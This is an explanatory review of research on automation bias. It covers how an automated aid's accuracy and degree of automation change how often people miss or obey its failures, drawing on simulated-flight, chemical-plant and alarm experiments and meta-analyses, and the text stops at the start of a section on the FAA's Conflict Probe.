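# How an automated aid's accuracy and degree of automation affect human error when the aid fails

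## What counts as an error when an automated aid fails

An automated aid is a device or program that does part of a person's task or gives advice on it, such as a cockpit warning display or software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The person usually remains responsible for the outcome and has some other way to check the facts, such as a dial, the raw image or a second test. Organisations introduce these aids to reduce human error, and the aids often do reduce it. But no aid is right every time, and people who work with one sometimes miss problems it fails to detect, or do the wrong thing because it recommended it.

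An aid's accuracy and its degree of automation might both change how often people make errors when it fails. Accuracy, also called reliability, is the share of cases in which the aid is correct. Degree of automation is how much of the task the aid takes over, from pointing out information to recommending a decision or carrying it out. A well-known claim about accuracy is that an aid below roughly 70 percent is worse than no aid. A well-known claim about degree of automation, called the "lumberjack effect", is that more automation improves routine work but makes failures more damaging. Both claims are hard to judge without first defining an error, because published studies use the word for several different things.

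### Omission and commission

Researchers call the general problem automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. It produces omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong output. The definition fits commission errors better, since someone who misses an unreported problem has not followed a recommendation unless the aid's silence counts as one. With a warning system, silence does count, because the absence of an alarm implies that no action is needed.

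Blind compliance means acting on an alarm without checking it, and blind reliance means assuming nothing is wrong because no alarm sounds, also without checking. Cross-checking, the alternative to both, means verifying the aid's output against other information.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on four years of experiments, defines commission errors to include two different lapses: following a wrong directive because one hasn't checked the other instruments, and following it despite seeing that they contradict it. An observer who records only button presses cannot tell the two lapses apart, though a remedy for one might not prevent the other.

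Professionals make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

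### An experiment with a known failure rate

An experiment needs an unaided group to show how pilots who followed a false alarm would have done with no alarm system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included one in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's NASA report gives more of the numbers from what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when one or more gauges drifted into a red zone. Gauges returned to normal after ten seconds in the red. There were 100 events in all. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters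 told these students that the aid was good but imperfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events. On six it stayed silent when the student should have responded, and on six it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. On the six wrong directives, students with the aid did what it recommended 3.92 times on average, or 65 percent. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on the silent events at 65 percent, but its own mean gives 59, and Aviation Today likewise has 41 percent missed.)

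The aided students' miss rate of 41 percent was 38 points higher than the unaided group's, and the aid's presence explains that gap. Without the unaided group for comparison, the miss rate might only mean that the task was hard or the students bored. The aid was 94 percent reliable at announcing events, but the students guessed 81 percent on average, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain their errors. They also don't seem to have spent the attention they saved on something else, since their joystick tracking was no better than the unaided group's and they rated the work as equally hard. Students who felt more strongly that the aid allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

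Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing a silent event, but only the correct response counted on the 88 ordinary events. This difference probably explains part of why the unaided students caught 97 percent of the silent events but got only 82 percent of the ordinary ones right.

### Conditional error and overall error

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, participants with the aid did worse than those without it on the events where the aid stayed silent, but better over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Both results can hold because the aided group made fewer errors on the remaining events. The abstract says that participants without the aid out-performed those with it on a monitoring task, which describes the first result but not the second.

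| Events | Mean errors with the aid | Mean errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was correct | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 3.92 | about 0 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The aid prevented about eleven errors per student and caused about six. The bottom row is relevant to deciding whether to install the aid, while the two rows above it are needed to judge how well people catch its failures.

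The relation between these rows holds for any aid, because on every case the aid is either wrong or right. Let *r* be the aid's accuracy. Then

overall error = (1 − *r*) × (error rate when the aid is wrong) + *r* × (error rate when the aid is right).

The conditional error rate is the error rate when the aid is wrong. In this experiment it was 6.36 errors in 12 events, or 53 percent, while the error rate when the aid was right was 5.6 percent. The aid was wrong in 12 percent of events and right in 88 percent, so the overall error rate was 0.12 × 53 percent plus 0.88 × 5.6 percent, or 11.3 percent.

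Conditional error can therefore get much worse while overall error improves. Suppose a better aid for the same task were correct 98 percent of the time, and students relaxed enough to go along with 80 percent of its failures. If they still erred on 5.6 percent of the cases it got right, overall error would fall to about 7 percent. A study that reported only overall performance would show an improvement but omit the 80 percent figure, which an analyst would need to estimate how often people err when the aid fails.

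The same identity gives the break-even reliability, the accuracy at which people perform equally well with and without the aid. If the two error rates in the experiment stayed fixed whatever the aid's accuracy, the aided students would match the unaided group's 16.3 percent error rate when the aid was about 77 percent accurate. This figure applies only to one task with one scoring rule. The assumption of fixed error rates is also doubtful, since people may check a poor aid more often than a good one, and the conditional error rate would then change with *r*.

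Besides conditional error and performance relative to no aid, many studies report return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task by hand after the automation has stopped working. For example, an autopilot disconnects, and the experimenter measures how well the pilot then holds altitude. The person generally knows, or soon finds out, that the automation has stopped. There is no wrong output to follow, so commission errors cannot occur. The experimenter is measuring something closer to retained skill and how well the person had kept track of the situation. A pilot could recover smoothly from a disconnected autopilot and still obey a false fire warning, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other. Researchers use "performance when automation fails" for both return-to-manual performance and responses to wrong output.

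### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the students' experiment, the aid stayed silent in half of its failures and gave a wrong directive in the other half. Most real aids fail in one of these ways more often than the other, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each occurs.

Suppose an alarm screens 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain a real problem. It sounds for 75 percent of the real problems (its hit rate) and 25 percent of the harmless cases (its false alarm rate).

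| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75 hits | 225 false alarms | 300 |
| Silence | 25 misses | 675 correct silences | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The aid is correct in 75 + 675 = 750 of 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 75 percent. But the operator responds to either an alarm or silence, and the two differ in reliability. Of the 300 alarms, 75 are true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 25 percent, so an operator who acts on every alarm (blind compliance) is wrong three times in four. Of the 700 silences, 675 are correct, a negative predictive value (NPV) of about 96 percent, so an operator who trusts every silence (blind reliance) is wrong about once in 28.

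Suppose an operator works this out and sensibly cross-checks every alarm and accepts every silence. If the checks are perfect, the operator catches all 225 false alarms and misses the 25 problems that the aid missed. The conditional error rate looks good at 25 out of 250 aid failures, or 10 percent, but it is zero for false alarms and 100 percent for misses, which may be the only failures that matter in a hospital or a power plant.

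The predictive values also depend on how common real problems are. If 500 of the 1,000 cases contained a problem and the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, accuracy would still be 75 percent, but PPV and NPV would both be 75 percent. An operator would have good reason to treat the alarm quite differently, even though the device had not changed. A useless aid can also have high accuracy. An alarm that never sounds is right on 900 of the original 1,000 cases, which is 15 percentage points better than the working alarm. Two experiments that both report an "80 percent reliable" aid may therefore have exposed people to very different patterns of alarms and silences.

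### Stages, levels and degree of automation

The degree of automation needs the same care. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided tasks into four stages that roughly match the steps a person takes to process information. An intensive care patient who is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can illustrate these stages.

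1. **Information acquisition.** A monitor collects heart rate, temperature and blood pressure, and highlights the abnormal readings.
2. **Information analysis.** Software combines the readings and displays "probable sepsis".
3. **Decision selection.** The software recommends a particular antibiotic and dose.
4. **Action implementation.** An infusion pump delivers the drug.

A failure looks different at each stage. If the monitor does not highlight a falling blood pressure, the number is still on the screen for a nurse to read. If the software labels the sepsis as heart failure, the doctor has to redo the interpretation to find the mistake. If it recommends an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic, the doctor has to reconsider the choice of treatment and perhaps the diagnosis behind it. Once the pump is running, there may be little time to do any of this. It is therefore reasonable to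 expect later-stage failures to be harder to catch, but experiments are needed to show whether they are.

The students' monitoring aid both announced events and recommended responses, so it covered more than one stage. When the aid stayed silent, the student had to notice the event unprompted. When it gave a wrong directive, the student had to resist the response it prompted. The experiment varied neither the stage nor the accuracy of the aid, so its 41 and 65 percent error rates should not be read as a comparison between failures of information and failures of recommendation.

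Each stage can also be automated at different levels, depending on how much say the person keeps. At a low level of automation in the decision stage, software might list several antibiotics for the doctor to choose from. At a higher level, it would pick one and wait for approval. At a still higher level, it would order the drug unless the doctor vetoed it in time.

Stages and levels together give the degree of automation. A later stage counts as more automation, and so does a higher level within the same stage. One system clearly has a higher degree than another if it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one or more of them. For example, software that diagnoses sepsis and recommends a drug has a higher degree than software that only diagnoses it. Two systems can't be ranked this way when one has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other is more automated at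 a later stage. One hospital might have a fully automatic diagnosis with no advice on treatment, and another a manual diagnosis followed by a short list of suggested drugs. Nobody has a convincing way to weigh a level at one stage against a level at another, so neither system has the higher degree. Even when systems can be ranked, the ranking doesn't measure how far apart they are. A move from diagnosis to recommendation may matter far more than a move from a list of drugs to a single one.

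### Moderators and pooled evidence

A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of an effect. For example, in a follow-up experiment by Skitka, 144 students flew the same kind of simulation alone or in pairs. Students who got the usual instructions made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Students whose training explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, made 2.59. This training therefore moderated commission errors, but it had no detectable effect on omission errors. Adding a second crew member had no detectable effect on either type of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each directive. Accuracy and degree of automation are also candidate moderators. The question is whether changing them changes the conditional error rate, and by how much.

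Single experiments of this size often cannot answer that, so researchers turn to meta-analysis. They collect the relevant studies, convert each result to a common measure, and combine the results, usually giving larger studies more weight. They can then test whether the effect is bigger in studies with, say, more accurate aids. Such a pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies accuracy directly, because studies with accurate aids may also differ in their tasks, participants and scoring. The conversion can also put a missed gauge, a total score and a clumsy manual recovery on the same scale, and the resulting average does not estimate any one of them.

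## How an aid's accuracy changes following and checking

A more accurate aid fails less often, but people may catch a smaller share of the failures that remain. The usual explanation runs in four steps:

1. A person works with the aid and finds that its output is nearly always right.
2. Checking takes time and attention, and most checks only confirm the output, so the person checks less.
3. The aid eventually fails, and the failure looks just like correct output until somebody checks.
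4. Because the person now checks fewer cases, the failure is more likely to get through.

This can happen even when operators are careful. Checking a silent alarm is worthwhile only if the chance that the silence is wrong, multiplied by the harm of missing a problem, exceeds the burden of the check. If missing a problem is 20 times as bad as making a check, operators should check silences when more than 5 percent of them are wrong, which means an NPV below 95 percent. An operator who moves from an alarm with an NPV of 90 percent to one with 98 percent should therefore stop checking silences altogether. If the earlier checks were perfect, the conditional rate of omission errors rises from zero to 100 percent. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe engineering models of monitoring with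 similar logic, in which people look at information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it.

Much of that effect comes from having other work to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency, the tendency to monitor an aid too little. They concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Someone with a single task could easily keep checking a very accurate aid, so accuracy should matter less in that case.

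Each step can also fail. A person may misjudge the aid's accuracy, keep checking out of caution, or see contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. The evidence for the second step, that people check less when the aid is more accurate, is more limited than the evidence that they follow it more.

### Pooled rates of following and checking

In a University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled experiments on how people respond to imperfect aids. Schuler searched six databases for work published between January 1996 and June 2021. Of 20,485 distinct records, 19 met the criteria, and their reference lists supplied three more. In all 22, participants did at least two tasks at once, and an aid for one task gave a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a threat was present.

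Schuler recorded how often participants followed the aid without checking and how often they checked. A third category, agreement, covered studies in which participants followed the aid but might have checked first. Schuler used multilevel models, which treat results from the same article as related, and let the slope differ between articles.

| Response | Articles | Data points | Average rate | Slope |
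|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance with alarms | 12 | 93 | 44% | .74 on PPV |
| Cross-checking of alarms | 3 | 21 | 59% | −.52 on PPV |
| Blind reliance on silences | 9 | 82 | 60% | .89 on NPV |
| Cross-checking of silences | 2 | 20 | 35% | −.90 on NPV |

A slope of .74 means that blind compliance was 7.4 percentage points higher for each 10-point increase in PPV. The share of silences that participants checked was 9 points lower for each 10-point increase in NPV. All four slopes differed reliably from zero. The two slopes for blind following did not differ detectably (p = .37), and the evidence that checking changes more steeply with NPV than with PPV is weak (p = .08).

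The fitted lines for blind following and checking cross at a PPV of about 70 percent for alarms and an NPV of about 60 percent for silences. Below those values, participants checked more often than they followed blindly, and above them they followed blindly more often than they checked. (One sentence in Schuler's discussion has this the wrong way round, but the results and the conclusion both support the version given here.)

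These crossings are weaker evidence than the slopes. Nobody can both check an alarm and follow it unchecked, yet the average rates of checking and blind compliance for alarms add up to 103 percent, because the checking rate comes from three articles and the compliance rate from twelve. A crossing between lines fitted to different sets of studies doesn't show that any individual switches from checking to following at that point. The crossings are also different from the claimed 70 percent threshold for whether an aid helps at all, although Schuler notes that the numbers are close.

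The pooled studies support the claim that people follow more accurate aids more. The evidence that people check them less comes from three articles for alarms and two for silences. Schuler also tried overall accuracy as the predictor, for studies that did not separate alarms from silences. Blind following again rose with accuracy (slope = .57), but checking showed no relation to accuracy (p = .78). Only two articles in that analysis measured checking, so the lack of a relation could easily be due to a lack of data. The models also treated everything else the experimenters varied, including workload and participants' age, as random noise.

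### When blind following measures error

Schuler's rates cover all alarms or all silences, not just the wrong ones. They can stand in for a conditional error rate, but only on certain assumptions. Suppose an operator follows a share *f* of alarms without checking, checks a share *c*, and ignores the rest. Let *m* be the probability that a check fails to prevent the error. If the operator treats true and false alarms alike until checking them, then

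commission error rate, given a false alarm = *f* + *c* × *m*.

If checks always work, *m* is zero and the commission error rate equals the rate of blind compliance. Under the same assumptions, the omission error rate when the aid misses a problem equals the rate of blind reliance on its silence. Schuler's slope would then mean that raising PPV from 60 to 90 percent raises the probability of obeying a false alarm by about 22 percentage points.

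The equivalence can fail in two ways. An operator may notice something odd about a false alarm without deliberately checking it, for example by glimpsing a normal reading on a nearby gauge. Blind compliance would then be lower for false alarms than for true ones, and the pooled rate would overstate the error. An operator may also check and still obey the alarm, which is a commission error under Skitka's definition. In that case *m* is above zero and blind compliance understates the error.

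Agreement with the aid cannot be used in place of either rate. An operator who always sees the true state of the system and never makes a mistake will agree with a 60 percent accurate aid 60 percent of the time and with a 90 percent accurate aid 90 percent of the time. Agreement then rises with accuracy at a slope of 1, even though the conditional error rate is zero at every level of accuracy. Schuler gives the same warning about the agreement data, whose slope for alarms was .81.

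### Unequal reactions to alarms and silences

Schuler describes a Berlin laboratory experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with the help of an alarm system while doing a second task. Participants reduced their blind compliance by roughly 25 percent when PPV fell from 90 to 70 percent, and reduced their blind reliance by the same amount when NPV fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Gérard and Manzey concluded that people are more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, and suggested that they try especially hard to avoid omission errors.

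People reacted about four times as strongly to a one-point change in NPV as to a one-point change in PPV. But a fall in PPV from 90 to 70 percent triples the share of alarms that are false, from 10 to 30 percent. A fall in NPV from 98 to 93 percent multiplies the share of silences that are wrong by three and a half, from 2 to 7 percent. If people respond to how many times more often they find the aid wrong, the two reactions are nearly equal. This may partly explain why Schuler found no clear difference between the slopes for blind compliance and blind reliance across studies.

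The design also makes it hard to separate the effects of PPV and NPV, because Gérard and Manzey changed only how common real problems were and kept the alarm's detection ability the same. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used the same range of conditions, with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 40 percent. Those two rates imply the following approximate figures for the five conditions.

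| Cases with a real problem | PPV | NPV | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 61% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | 64% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| 82% | 90% | 41% | 76% |

PPV and NPV move in opposite directions, so the participants whose aid was most reliable when silent also had the least reliable alarms. A participant in the second row who began checking when the aid was silent might have been reacting to the lower NPV or to the greater number of problems. Overall accuracy changes much less than either PPV or NPV, rising by 15 points across the five conditions.

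Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also affect how people respond when an aid is silent. Schuler describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues (2007) with aids that were 60 percent reliable and made only one type of mistake. An aid that only missed problems changed how people responded to its silence, whereas an aid that only gave false alarms changed how they responded to both its alarms and its silence. Manzey and colleagues saw no obvious sign that false alarms affected responses to silence, but they note that their experiments were not designed to detect this. If the effect is real, an organisation that accepts more false alarms to reduce misses might also change how often its operators check when the alarm is quiet.

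### Probability matching and all-or-nothing responding

An average compliance rate of 70 percent might mean that everyone follows seven alarms in ten, or that seven people in ten follow every alarm and the rest follow none. Researchers call the first pattern probability matching when the rate roughly equals the aid's positive predictive value (PPV), and they call the second all-or-nothing or extreme responding.

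Probability matching, or responding to alarms about as often as they are true, can produce more errors than responding to every alarm. Suppose 80 percent of alarms are true and the operator has no way to check them. An operator who responds to every alarm is right 80 percent of the time. One who responds to a random 80 percent of alarms is right 68 percent of the time, with 64 percent coming from responding to true alarms and 4 percent from ignoring false ones. Although always responding is more accurate overall, it produces a commission error on every false alarm, compared with 80 percent of false alarms under probability matching.

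Bliss and colleagues (1995) tested alarm systems in which 25, 50 or 75 percent of alarms were true. Manzey and colleagues report that most participants roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. About 10 percent responded all-or-nothing, either to every alarm when 75 percent were true or to none when 25 percent were. In a later review of several of his own studies, Bliss (2003) found that 0 to 12 percent of participants responded all-or-nothing when they could check the alarms, compared with up to 52 percent when they couldn't.

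Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 participants. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals for the simulated plant while deciding whether containers of the finished product needed reworking. An alarm flagged containers it classified as faulty. Before the main task, participants practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the experimenters then showed them the alarm's true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. The results therefore show how people respond when they know the aid's accuracy quite well, which many operators at work do not.

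In the experiment that offered no way to check, average compliance rose from about 16 percent of alarms at a PPV of 10 percent to almost all alarms at 70 and 90 percent. False alarms looked the same as true ones, so the conditional rate of commission errors must have risen similarly. Most individuals with lower PPVs were not probability matching, although their average response rates resembled it. Of the 35 participants with a PPV of 50 percent or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and the other 16 responded to some. Even participants with a mixed strategy had average response rates higher than the PPV, such as 47 percent at a PPV of 30 percent and 66 percent at a PPV of 50 percent.

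An average conditional error rate can hide the same kind of split. If half the operators obey every false alarm and half ignore every alarm, the average is 50 percent, but a new operator's rate will be near zero or near 100 percent. Adding a second operator also protects less than it would if each person erred at random on half the cases, because in some pairs both operators will always obey.

### Cost of checking

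Few participants ignored alarms once they could check them. Manzey and colleagues let 80 participants open a menu and view perfectly accurate data on a container, which took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic task. Checking was the most common response to alarms at every PPV up to 70 percent. At 90 percent, participants more often complied without checking, though only 5 of the 16 did so for nearly all alarms in the later block.

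The percentage of correct decisions on alarms consequently fell as the alarms became more trustworthy, from 98 percent at a PPV of 10 percent to 82 percent at a PPV of 70 percent, then rose slightly to 87 percent at a PPV of 90 percent. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the figures combine errors on false alarms with errors on true ones. At a PPV of 90 percent, participants got 13 percent of alarms wrong although only 10 percent were false, so they must have failed to act on some true alarms.

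Participants seem to have checked more often than the points justified. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a check was worth four points multiplied by the chance that the unchecked response was wrong. The arithmetic task earned 1.5 points per order. In the experiment without checking, participants whose alarms had low or medium PPVs completed an order about every ten seconds, so an eight-second check took time that could have earned a little over one point. On this rough calculation, a check was worthwhile only if the unchecked response had at least a nearly 30 percent chance of being wrong. Yet at a PPV of 10 percent, participants checked almost all alarms, although ignoring them would have been wrong only 10 percent of the time.

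Participants treated the same risk differently at the other end of the scale. At a PPV of 90 percent, complying without checking also carries a 10 percent chance of error, but most participants often accepted it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people found missing a real fault worse than reworking a good container, despite the equal penalties, perhaps because they were playing the part of operators in a chemical plant. Alternatively, people may find an error more tolerable when they make it by following the aid. The two explanations have different implications for design, because people who dislike misses should also check carefully when the aid is silent, whereas people who prefer to go along with the aid would be more willing to accept its silence.

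The results for silences give some support to the idea that participants disliked misses. Participants checked about 40 percent of silences when NPV was 93 percent and none when it was 98 percent. The same difference in NPV had no visible effect in the experiment where participants could not check. Based on points alone, neither group should have checked silences, since the chance of a miss was at most 7 percent.

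The two remaining experiments, with 60 participants each, made checking harder. One required a second measurement, which lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. This reduced checking only somewhat, and by similar amounts across conditions. The other added a third task, which had a bigger effect. At a PPV of 70 percent, participants complied with most alarms without checking, and 3 of the 12 people with a PPV of 10 percent ignored more than 90 percent of alarms. When NPV fell from 98 to 93 percent, checking of silences rose only to about 9 percent, compared with 40 percent under the lighter workload.

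This comparison fits the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which linked complacency to competing tasks. No single slope can describe how accuracy affects checking, because the same change in the same alarm produced a reaction more than four times as large under one workload as under another. Schuler's pooled slopes average over such differences, so anyone applying them to a control room would need to know how busy its operators are.

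### Errors when the advice is wrong

A more direct test sets the aid's accuracy at two or more levels and counts errors only on the cases where it fails. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) summarises one such test, in which Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used a simulated flight task. Participants flew manually while an aid monitored several displays at a reliability of 87, 98 or 99.7 percent. They monitored less as reliability rose, and those with a highly reliable aid detected fewer of the failures it missed than those with a less reliable one. This result did not change with experience over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

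Onnasch and colleagues contrast this finding with several studies that suggest people adjust their monitoring almost optimally to an aid's reliability. Both results can be true, because adjusting well to a more reliable aid means checking it less, and someone who checks less will usually catch a smaller share of its failures. A rising error rate when the aid fails is therefore not enough to show that operators have misjudged the aid. An experimenter also needs a standard for how much checking was worthwhile, which must account for what the operators gained on their other tasks.

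Gegoff and colleagues studied advice rather than alarms. On each of 120 missions, their 193 participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, with a recommendation from an aid that was either 65 or 90 percent reliable. Participants could work out when the recommendation was wrong from the map, the vehicles' characteristics and the hazards on their routes, all of which were on display. Half also saw how the aid had adjusted its scores for each hazard.

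Across both displays combined, the aid's reliability had no detectable effect on how often participants rejected a wrong plan (p = .11). With the more detailed display, participants rejected 76 percent of wrong plans from the less reliable aid and 65 percent from the more reliable one, so the conditional rate of commission errors rose from 24 to 35 percent. With the less detailed display, there was no detectable difference. The test of whether reliability's effect differed between the displays was not significant either (p = .12), so these results do not show that the extra detail caused the effect.

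Commission errors rose 11 points as reliability rose 25 points, a slope of about .44, which is shallower than Schuler's .74 for blind compliance. But the two slopes aren't strictly comparable. Gegoff and colleagues counted the aid as unreliable whenever it gave inaccurate information, even if the plan it recommended was still the right one. An aid they counted as 90 percent reliable therefore recommended the wrong vehicle on fewer than 10 percent of missions. Their participants also had only one main task, which should have made checking easier than in the multi-task studies Schuler pooled. Participants with the more reliable aid trusted it more and made correct decisions faster, in 14.3 seconds compared with 17.2. Trust and speed can evidently change a good deal without a detectable change in how often people reject wrong advice overall.

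A more recent experiment found a clearer effect of accuracy. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 36 students to judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or to an ellipse. The students had up to two seconds per shape, and an avatar above it suggested an answer. In separate sessions, the suggestions were 82 percent accurate, 50 percent accurate or absent. Participants were significantly less accurate when the 82 percent aid was wrong than when it was right, but there was no significant difference with the 50 percent aid.

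This is the direction the mechanism predicts, but the experiment compares useful advice with useless advice. In a choice between two categories, a suggestion that is right half the time contains no information, so participants had no reason to follow it. The result doesn't show what would happen if an adviser's accuracy improved from, for example, 80 to 95 percent. Zhang and colleagues also excluded four participants whose accuracy on difficult shapes fell below 50 percent when the better aid was wrong, reasoning that they were not engaging with the task. These participants may have been the ones who followed the aid most blindly. Excluding them probably made the conditional error rate for the better aid look lower than it was.

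In a follow-up with another 36 students, Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed trials with each aid and unaided trials within each session. Wrong suggestions still reduced accuracy, especially on difficult shapes, but the researchers reported no larger drop with the 82 percent aid than with the other. They suggest that participants had trouble keeping track of which aid was which, even though each had its own avatar. People may need to use one aid for a while before its accuracy affects how they respond to its failures. This could matter to someone who uses several AI tools in the same day, or one tool that is much better at some kinds of case than others.

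These experiments support the direction of Schuler's slopes more than their size. Zhang and colleagues and Gegoff and colleagues each used only two levels of accuracy, so their results cannot show whether errors rise steadily or jump at some point. In both studies, the effect also appeared in one arrangement but not in another.

### The first failure

Most of these experiments average over many failures, and participants often learn from the early ones. An operator at work may encounter failures much less often. Someone who handles 20 cases a day with an aid that is 99.7 percent reliable will encounter a failure about once every 17 working days, almost always after a long run of correct output. An average over dozens of failures in one afternoon poorly predicts how that person will respond.

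Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, focused on the first time an aid failed after being repeatedly correct. They compared wrong advice, which they associate with automation bias, with missing advice, which they associate with complacency. This comparison can help separate two ways a run of success might harm performance. People who have stopped keeping track of the situation should struggle in both cases, because even when no advice appears, they must work out the answer from a poor starting point. But people who have kept track and tend to defer to the aid should struggle only when its advice is wrong.

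Missing advice from a decision aid also differs from a silent alarm. An alarm is silent most of the time, so when it misses a problem, the silence looks like normal operation. If a decision aid usually makes a recommendation, a missing one can alert the person. A low error rate when advice is missing would therefore not imply a low error rate when an alarm fails to sound.

An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2012), which Schuler also describes, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. Their bias towards following the aid developed over time, but an error by the aid affected their behaviour more than further correct performance did. One failure could therefore undo some of the habit built up over a long run of success. In an experiment with many failures, people would be more careful by the later failures, so the average conditional error rate would understate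 the rate for the first failure.

### Accuracy that changes over time

The effect of accuracy also depends on how quickly people notice that an aid has become better or worse. In two experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), which Schuler summarises, participants classified simulated underwater vessels on their own and then accepted or rejected an aid's classification. The aid was either 75 percent reliable throughout or alternated between 55 and 95 percent. Participants were slow to use the aid more when it started out poor and improved, but they cut back by a larger amount when it started out good and got worse.

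Quicker withdrawal from a deteriorating aid is reassuring, since delay is more dangerous when reliability falls than when it rises. If reliability falls from 95 to 55 percent, failures become nine times as common, and people will keep accepting the same share of wrong outputs until they change their habits. But in a later experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), with aids that were 60 or 90 percent reliable, participants adjusted slowly and tended to underuse the aid at first. The people in all these experiments also had many trials to learn from. A gradual decline over months, with little feedback on which cases the aid got wrong, would be harder to notice.

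Telling people the aid's accuracy may not solve this. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave participants a 75 percent reliable aid for a simulated warehouse task and told different groups that it was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable. Schuler reports that these statements did not affect how much participants complied with the aid or relied on it. Participants seem to have gone by their own experience instead.

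A more accurate belief about an aid does not guarantee that a person will catch its failures. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Merritt and colleagues that tracked people's perceptions of an aid as its reliability changed. How well participants adjusted their trust and reliability estimates did not significantly predict whether they identified the aid's failures. To catch a failure, a person has to check the right case and recognise that the output is wrong.

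## The claimed threshold near 70 percent accuracy

The claim that an aid less than about 70 percent accurate is worse than no aid comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which pooled published experiments. The threshold is an estimate of the accuracy at which people perform equally well with and without the aid, counting both the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. It does not mark a point at which people suddenly go along with more of the aid's failures.

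### How Wickens and Dixon reached 70 percent

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describe the method in detail. An experiment had to meet four conditions to enter the pool:

1. Participants could see all the raw data, and the aid had no information that they lacked.
2. The experiment had an unaided condition and at least one condition with an imperfect aid.
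3. The publication gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.
4. Participants had met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it made some.

The first condition means that the threshold does not apply to an aid with its own source of information, such as a blood test for something no doctor could see. The fourth means that the threshold is a poor guide to what happens when an aid fails for the first time and its user thought it never would.

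Wickens and Dixon made 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance and gave each an impact score. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. Experiments with several levels of reliability could also produce scores of 2 and −2. For example, if people did worse with an 80 percent reliable aid than with none, and worse still with a 60 percent reliable one, the first comparison scored −1 and the second −2. A straight line fitted to the scores rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

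The number of experiments behind this line is unclear. The abstract refers to 20 studies, but Rein and colleagues count 16. Their figures are also inconsistent, because they kept nine of the 16 but name eight that they dropped, which makes 17.

The scoring has larger problems. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants, so a serious harm in a small experiment can score 0 while a slight harm in a large one scores −1. Only experiments that tested several aids could produce the extreme scores. The comparisons also mix error rates with response times, and some concern a second task that participants did alongside the aided one. The 70 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of the threshold for errors alone.

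### The FAA re-analysis

The FAA wanted a minimum accuracy for Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. The agency was considering showing the software's warnings on the radar controller's screen as well.

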